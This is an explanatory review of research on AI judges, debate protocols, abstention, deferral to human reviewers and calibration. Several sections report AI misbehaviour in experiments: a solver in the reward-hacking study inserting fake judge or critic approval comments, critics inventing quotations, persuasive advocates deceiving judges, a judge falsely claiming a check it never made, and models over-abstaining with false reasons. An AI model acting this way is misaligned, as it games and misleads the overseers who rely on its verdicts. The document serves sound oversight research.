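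Both faults appear in a test on legal authorities. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to pick the right legal holding or answer that none of the options was correct. Most generative language models rarely abstained and often picked a wrong holding. Jev, a model trained to give accurate probabilities, picked the fewest wrong holdings but abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a correct answer. A lawyer might well prefer Jev's results, since looking up a case takes time but a wrong citation in a court filing can bring sanctions.

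Simply adding an answer option can also cause models to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 logic problems whose answers were all "true" or "false". Adding "unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. A random word such as "triangular" had a similar effect, and one model's response described its choice of "cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". Without the extra option, the models answered about 66% of the skipped questions correctly.

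Ling and colleagues treat these abstentions as a failure, but whether they are depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Guessing would be right half the time, so 66% is far from certainty. The models got about 21% of all the problems wrong without the extra option and about 6% with it. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the option lowers the average loss from about 0.21 to 0.13. It raises the average loss only when an abstention is more than about 43% as bad as an error. Scoring the models by accuracy alone hides this benefit, as it does on ordinary benchmarks.

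The models failed more clearly at explaining their abstentions. When asked why they had abstained, they gave the reason that the question couldn't be answered in at least 95% of cases, although every question had an answer. A judge that makes this mistake may ask for evidence it already has when it should reason more carefully or defer to a stronger model.

Training can penalise both faults at once. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining when a question lacks necessary information and penalises it for abstaining when the question is complete. Someone must first label each question as complete or incomplete. This is easy when the researchers removed the information themselves, but much harder for real disputes, as the disagreement between Xu's two reviewers suggests.

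## Debate experiments: how advocates change a judge's verdict and confidence

Unlike the evidence in most of those tests, the arguments in experiments with advocates are written to persuade the judge. Most of these experiments measure only whether the judge picks the right side, but a few also record its confidence.

### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured how confident deception affects a judge. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally, while another received a false answer and had to defend it forcefully, without admitting any doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, the second model might say "Absolutely not" and cite sharks' unique immune system. Neither model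 could reply to the other. A judge from the same model family read both answers in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at word limits from 30 to 300.

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each case by the judge's confidence:

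confidence-weighted rate = (total confidence in verdicts for the false answer) / (total confidence in all verdicts).

The judge's confidence is its rating divided by 5, multiplied by a probability taken from the model's tokens. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. The calculation uses the probability of the answer with the highest token probability, even if the judge picked a different answer.

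If the judge is equally confident when right and when wrong, the weighted rate equals the plain one. The weighted rate doesn't show how much abstaining would help. Suppose a judge picks the false answer in 20 of 100 cases, with confidence 0.8 every time. Its weighted rate is 20%, and no threshold can separate its errors from its correct verdicts. Another judge picks the false answer in 40 of 100 cases with confidence 0.3, and the true one in the other 60 with confidence 0.8. Its weighted rate is also 20% (12 / (12 + 48)), but a threshold of 0.5 would remove every error and leave 60% coverage.

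For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when arguments were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, it rose again for Mistral 7B, and less sharply for the Llama and Granite models, but stayed comparatively low for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short arguments give the judge too little to go on and very long ones overwhelm it with rhetoric. Most of the models also did worse on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick them.

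Judges' stated confidence was usually lower when they picked the false answer. But Phi-4's stayed fairly high, so a confidence threshold would probably miss many of its wrong answers.

Only the advocate for the false answer was allowed to be persuasive, so the experiment tests how the judge rules when the correct answer has an unpersuasive advocate. Agarwal and Khanna also report no condition in which the judge saw the two answers without any arguments, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

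Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded each judge's choice before and after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Model judges gained little in most settings, whereas human judges improved. An operator therefore can't assume a debate format that helps one judge will help another, even if both start with similar accuracy.

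### Advocates who both expect to win

A judge might ask the advocates how sure they are. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue six policy motions in 60 three-round debates. After every speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so a well-calibrated group of debaters would average 50%, however unequal their skills. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves.

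| Opponent | Average confidence, first round | Average confidence, last round | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, after learning that its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The models' confidence rose even though each had by then read its opponent's case. When both sides report 83% confidence, a judge can't use those numbers to tell which is right. An advocate's confidence in winning is also different from its belief in a claim, and these policy motions had no correct answers to compare that confidence with.

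A prompt that told the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the average rise in confidence to about 3 points (from 67.0% to 70.1%), but confidence was still far above 50%. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't test whether the more confident side won more often, because their AI jury was too unreliable. Judges disagreed about the winner, and the same debate sometimes got a different verdict when judged again.

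### Earlier experiments with hidden texts

Debate first looked promising in experiments where the advocates could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories, and a tool confirmed whether the advocates' quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Making the advocates more persuasive raised accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies.

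Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the advocates. Three rounds of argument were no better than one.

In other cases, a single advocate argued for the answer it believed. The judge was just as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the advocate's answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge it had persuaded should have been about 84% sure, the same as before it read the argument. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected more of the right ones.

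### A critic that may agree

These formats mostly force an advocate to defend something false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let both advocates say what they believed. A proposer solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic (the same model in a different role) agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the format used for comparison, the only arguments the judge saw were the proposer's.

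The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms coloured grids. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of cases deserving the label that receive it with how often the judge is right when it uses the label. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. If 70% of the solutions were correct, accepting them all would give an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of about 41%.

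| Advocates / judge | Task | Problems solved alone, advocate / judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
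| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are within the margin of error. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in the consultancy. In the three pairings that benefited, the judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

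In every pairing, the advocate model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the gpt-oss pairing, it was slightly worse than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution, and in the small Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's.

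If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, an operator could use the critic's verdict instead. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might be dishonest. The critics in this experiment had no reason to mislead anyone, so it shows that a judge can learn from a good critic, but not that it can resist a dishonest one.

The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claim instead of summarising it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same work, Elasky and colleagues describe a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program treated a request as impossible only if s was below n, but the smallest achievable sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the bound and gave a failing input, n = 3 and s = 3, for which the smallest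 possible sum is 5. The judge then derived the bound itself, traced the input and rejected the program.

In another case, gpt-oss-20B was the judge and dismissed a correct objection with high confidence. The critic had said that the program worked for every input except zero. In a table of checks, the judge claimed that the program handled zero as a special case, but the code had no such case. Anyone who only skimmed the ruling would probably have mistaken the table for real verification.

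In the three successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's first message, without the rebuttals, gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. A single critique is therefore a good substitute for a full debate in this setting, and it takes less compute. Rebuttals might matter more if the critic were trying to deceive, because the proposer would then have false objections to answer.

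Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairings also used the most capable models overall, so something else about those models could explain the result. Code and puzzles also suit critics well because one failing input or one wrong cell proves an answer wrong, while an obfuscated argument has no comparable error to point to.

### An audit before trusting a verdict

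Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before using debate. Such an audit could be extended to cover deception and abstention:

1. Collect cases with known answers from the disputes that the judge will face. Include false claims, argued as well as an advocate can argue them.
2. Have the judge rule on each claim without a critique, and have the critic label the same claims. If the critic isn't clearly better, find a stronger one or defer these cases.
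3. Show the judge one critique per claim and have it rule again. Count newly rejected false claims and newly rejected true claims separately.
4. Read a sample of the rulings, including wrong ones, to see whether the judge tested the critic's point. If a program can repeat the test, run it.
5. Give the judge some critiques that are known to be false, and count how many it believes.
6. Set the confidence threshold on the rulings made after the critique.

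Wrong rulings belong in step 4 because the table's checking rates come only from correct verdicts. Step 6 is necessary because a critique can change the judge's confidence as well as its verdict, so a threshold set on rulings without critiques may no longer be safe.

If a critique corrects the judge on 10% of false claims and misleads it on another 2%, an audit with about 140 false claims would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level. Detecting a loss of accuracy on true claims takes a similar number of true claims.

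An operator could also apply step 4 to individual verdicts by having the system defer any case where the ruling only repeats what the critic said, regardless of the judge's stated confidence. None of the experiments described here tested this rule. The system would have to actually rerun the check to catch the error about the zero input.

### Letting the advocates change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had advocates try to settle the dispute between themselves:

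1. Two strong models answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each writes an argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The discussion ends when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker judge reads it and gives an answer.

The tests used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered an average of 19.6% correctly without help. In the table, "separate arguments" means the judge read a case from each model but the models didn't interact.

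| Advocates | Stronger advocate's first answer | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate did very badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Always trusting the stronger advocate would have scored 64.6%, more than Disagreement Resolution, but an operator would first need some labelled questions to identify that advocate.

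Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advocates, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from opposing arguments, while a weak one does better with a conclusion others have already reached.

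In this protocol, the advocates agreed on 607 of the 620 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, adopted their shared answer on 605 of those. It was wrong on about 230 questions, so the advocates must have agreed on a wrong answer in more than 200 of them. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

The advocates' stated confidence did little to show when they were wrong. They rated it as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before averaging the squared error. A model that always answers "high" would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, so it must have said "high" almost every time. The low scores on right answers could equally come from a model that is always confident, though Jiang and colleagues interpret them as good calibration.

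The protocol also assumes that the advocates are honest. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest advocate would undermine debate just as badly, but a willingness to change sides seems to add a weakness. Half of GPT-4o's recorded moves were switches to the right answer, and another 36% were switches away from it. A dishonest advocate that never changed sides could exploit such an opponent, leaving the judge with two advocates who agree.

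### Whether surviving disagreement should trigger deferral

An operator might have the judge defer only when the advocates still disagree at the end. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, that policy would have deferred just 12 cases and left more than 200 wrong verdicts in place.

Disagreement between models is a much more useful signal for deferral before they discuss a case than after. Suppose two models initially disagree on 200 of 1,000 disputes, and the judge is right on 63% of those after they talk. If it rules on all 200, it makes 74 errors. If a reviewer errs 10% of the time and each review counts as 0.05 of an error, deferring all 200 gives an expected loss equal to 30 errors. Deferring only the 2% of the 200 that remain unsettled after discussion would save about one error. A reviewer may well err more than 10% of the time on such hard cases, but deferring all 200 is still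 better than ruling on them unless the reviewer errs on more than 32%.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate erases the disagreement within a panel of judges. Before the debate, that disagreement was a strong warning sign, because the panel was right only about 65% of the time when the vote was close. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that when models debated multiple-choice questions, they converged and the judge became highly confident, whether or not the answer the models agreed on was right.

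Carro and colleagues found that discussion between judges can favour the wrong answer. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models.

When the rules assign each advocate a side, as in ordinary debate, the advocates always disagree at the end, so their disagreement is not evidence about the case. Disagreement is more informative when advocates can concede, but people can then exploit it. A buyer who wants a payment frozen could get this by instructing an AI advocate never to agree. The system should therefore collect answers from models that neither party controls and record them before any discussion, as with a panel of judges.

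If the advocates still disagree after an honest discussion but have identified the crux of their dispute, the judge can use it to decide what to do next. For example, if the dispute depends entirely on whether a delivery log is genuine, the judge can ask the courier about the log. If that fails, the judge can send the reviewer that one question with the case file, and the reviewer may need less time than if they started from the beginning.

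### Debate as a training method

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's weaknesses, so that its reward rises while its answers stop improving or get worse. This is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

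The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each problem. If six favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

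In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments, written as if by the judge or the critic, approving its own work. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, and the baseline gets worse if they continue too long.

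The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain subtle errors. They think debate training leads players to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to under 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply brought no advantage. Including a reply may therefore be worthwhile when the judge is weak and the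 critic has learned to bluff. Neither condition held in the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found debate useful.

The judge's instructions also cover claims it can't check. A solution may use standard undergraduate facts without proof, but the judge must count it as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a published competition solution without proving that result in full. The instructions warn that the solver may cite results that don't exist. Like the debate rules against fragile arguments, this rule puts the burden of proof on the party making the claim.

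The baseline judge had the same rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule helped. The rule clearly didn't prevent reward hacking by itself. It can also make a solution with the correct answer lose because the solution cites a real theorem without proving it. That may be acceptable in training, but a judge in a live dispute could ask for the proof first and abstain if none arrives.

### What forced verdicts leave unmeasured

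None of the main experiments in this section let a model judge abstain, defer or gather outside evidence before ruling. The judges had to pick one of two answers, label a solution correct or incorrect, choose from a list of options or name a winner. Agarwal and Khanna leave confidence thresholds and outside verification to future work. Khan and colleagues compared accuracy at different rejection thresholds and found it higher with debate than with consultancy at every one, but the thresholds were based on human judges' confidence.

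Kenton and colleagues (2026) mention that preliminary training runs with draws did no better than the baseline. They group these runs with others that used an untrained critic and give no separate figures, so it isn't clear how often the judge declared a draw or what a draw earned each player. In their main experiment, the solver and the critic each earned 0.5 when the eight verdicts split evenly, which is close to a draw.

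In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator compares each challenge with the reply to it and can find for either side or declare the point "unresolved". This third verdict is easy to add, but the tests with conflicting evidence showed that a judge may not use it when it should.

Judges that are equally accurate when forced to give a verdict can differ greatly in how much they gain from abstaining. Suppose two judges each get 80 of 100 debates right. The first makes all 20 of its errors among 40 low-confidence verdicts, while the second is wrong 20% of the time at every level of confidence. If a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.20, the first judge can reduce its average loss from 0.20 to 0.08 by abstaining on those 40 debates. The second can't get below 0.20, whatever confidence threshold it uses.

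A debate format could raise accuracy and still make a judge worse at abstaining, if the judge made fewer errors but was confident in the ones that remained. A format that didn't change accuracy would still be valuable if it shifted the errors to cases where the judge was unsure. Elasky and colleagues found that wrong acceptances fell, but they didn't compare this result with a judge that simply abstained when unsure. Such a judge might have avoided as many errors without a critic, though it would have decided fewer cases.

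Researchers could measure this with small changes to their protocols. They could record the judge's confidence before and after the arguments and plot selective risk against coverage for both, with separate plots for cases where the false side had the more skilful advocate. Even then, high confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), many of the debates exploited a known bias, and the most confident human judges were right less than half the time.

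## Studies of people: whether the human reviewer does better

Deferring to a person helps only if that person is right more often than the judge on the deferred cases, which are the hard ones. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two helped where people outperformed the AI and hurt where the AI outperformed them. An operator therefore has to find the cases where people still outperform the judge.

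### People on the cases an AI found hard

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such cases. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. An AI rater searched the web, quoted what it found and labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. The human raters were 475 online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking, and each sentence got five or six ratings from them.

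The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority of the human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People also found these sentences harder, though the AI's accuracy fell further. The human error rate was 19% on all the sentences and 29% on the deferred ones, so an operator who planned with the overall figure would have underestimated it by a third. Under the learning-to-defer rule, passing these cases on beats letting the AI rule only if each deferral costs less than about 0.11 of an error. If an abstention has a loss of 0.20, leaving all 280 undecided would have been better than either. (Jain and colleagues scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer,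 so some of the human errors may really be abstentions.)

The gain also depended on deferring few cases. With a threshold above about 74%, which would have sent nearly a third of the sentences to people, the combination was no better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 62% because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

Routing doesn't correct the AI's confident errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and roughly 125 of those were among the 1,638 it kept instead of sending to reviewers, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. An advocate can make this problem worse by making the judge confident in a false claim, because the judge then won't send that claim to the reviewer.

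### Answering what they know and trusting the model for the rest

People can improve on a model's accuracy without being able to tell when its arguments are wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect this happened in an influential experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). People who talked to a chatbot answered hard questions better than people or the chatbot did alone, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

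Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full and whose answers they could hardly have known beforehand.

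This fits a simple strategy of answering the question if you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. With this strategy, the reviewer gets 40 + 42 = 82 right, well above the model's 70, but accepts all 18 of the model's errors on the other 60. If a stronger model gets all 40 of the known questions right and 54 of the others, the reviewer scores 94, the same as the model alone, and accepts all 6 of the model's errors.

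The strategy therefore stops being oversight once the reviewer has no knowledge that the model lacks. When a judge defers to such a reviewer, the reviewer mostly repeats the judge's own doubtful verdict, and the system records it as a human decision.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 online workers answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Another group, who also read the model's arguments for both answers, was right 73% of the time, which wasn't reliably different from the model's score.

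The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It involved 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they went through four steps:

1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities.
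3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them research whether its answer was right. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Each person spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

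People moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't simply copying it. But their average confidence in its wrong answers still rose when they read them, and rose again after the research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. If an answer is 75% likely to be right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time, finding nothing justifies about 81% confidence. But because some searches would expose the error, average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so people must have missed contradictions, given too much weight to not finding any, or both.

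GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, so the finding about wrong answers comes from a small set. Its guidance on those 12 was also weak, as experts thought only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A lawyer or surgeon might have done much better with the same 20 minutes. Since people reviewed all of GPT-4's answers, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on just the ones it was unsure about.

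### Human judges and persuasive advocates

In a dispute, the reviewer may also hear from the advocates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is an early comparison of debate and consultancy using human judges. With human advocates, the judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time, so people are also vulnerable to confident deception.

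With AI advocates, accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy, not a significant difference. The 2023 models argued poorly. Judges rated them well below human debaters at engaging with their opponents' points, and judges were more accurate when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. Today's models are far more capable, so their effect on a reviewer may be closer to that of the human advocates.

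The judges' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were still wrong 12% of the time, more than twice the error rate such confidence allows. Accepting only those verdicts would have raised accuracy by just four points compared with accepting every verdict, so a system shouldn't treat a case as settled merely because the reviewer is certain.

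Some judges were much better than others. The best two made no errors in 36 human debates. By the exact bound used for setting thresholds, 36 verdicts without an error establish only that the error rate is at most 8%, and even that is optimistic because the researchers singled these two out by their results. Every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. An operator could find such people by testing reviewers on settled cases, then checking the best ones on a fresh set.

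A reviewer may also already have an opinion on the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups judged more accurately with a debate than with a single adviser (consultancy). Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence still rose with a debate, but by less than with a single adviser (9.9% against 20.0%).

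### What to show the reviewer

When a system defers a case to a person, it can also send the judge's verdict, the arguments on each side, or only the evidence. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using a separate group of people for each. The table shows how accurate individuals were on the 280 deferred sentences under some of these conditions.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
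| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Reliably worse than no help |
| Two write-ups for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

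Only the quoted evidence reliably raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The full write-up helped more when the AI was right, but people also followed it when the AI was wrong. This over-reliance is more harmful with deferral, because the deferred cases are the ones the judge most often gets wrong. If 95% of the verdicts were correct, seeing them might help reviewers overall, but there would be less reason to defer those cases.

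Telling people that the AI was unsure didn't solve the problem. The confidence shown for these sentences was never above 62%, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw both its verdict and its confidence still did worse than people with no help.

The two opposing write-ups were like a one-round debate without replies. They prevented over-reliance, but people may have just ignored them, and quoted evidence led to significantly better results. So if a system sends the reviewer only the point in dispute, it should probably include the relevant source passages. None of these studies compared sending only the disputed point with sending the full case file.

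Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study stated probabilities first, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. A first opinion may not help much if it is only a guess. It seems safer to let reviewers read the evidence and give their verdict without ever seeing the judge's. The system can then compare the two verdicts and send disagreements to a second reviewer.

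In Jain and colleagues' experiment, an AI that was trying to be accurate chose the evidence. An advocate could mislead the reviewer using only genuine quotations. In a dispute, the reviewer would therefore need evidence from both sides, and any the system has obtained independently.

### Practice and workload

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with more ratings per sentence. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences. Majority votes were right on 84.5%, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Combining ratings added about nine points on the deferred sentences, roughly twice what the evidence had added for individuals.

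Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. By a third round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first, and the system reached 90.3% without giving them help. In that round, quoted evidence no longer made a reliable difference. Showing people the AI's full write-up with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Operators therefore need to keep testing whether the information they show reviewers still helps as the reviewers gain experience.

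Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how accurate the reviewer is. With a reviewer error rate of 15.5% and a fee of 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of about 0.21, close to the 0.20 for abstaining. Deferring to the unassisted majority in the first round had an expected loss of about 0.34.

Human review takes many hours because each case needs several ratings. In the first round, people rated about 25 sentences an hour, so five or six ratings took about 13 minutes of working time per sentence. At that rate, the 280 deferred sentences would take about 60 hours, and all 1,918 would take about 420. With quoted evidence, people rated about 15 sentences an hour, so the same number of ratings took about 22 minutes. Those sentences were harder on average, so the evidence may not be what slowed people down.

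Recchia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per case. At that rate, one reviewer gets through 24 cases in an eight-hour day, and a panel of five needs five reviewer-days for the same 24. A legal or medical dispute can take far longer. An adversary could flood such a panel without submitting many extra cases.

### A task on which experts still do better

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgements about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question with no answer key. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

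The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. For most pairs, they had to combine scores from two researchers who had each rated one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

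Baig and colleagues found that two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents did about as well as guessing. Claude Opus 5 matched the researcher's preference in 51% of the pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the models' ranking means little.

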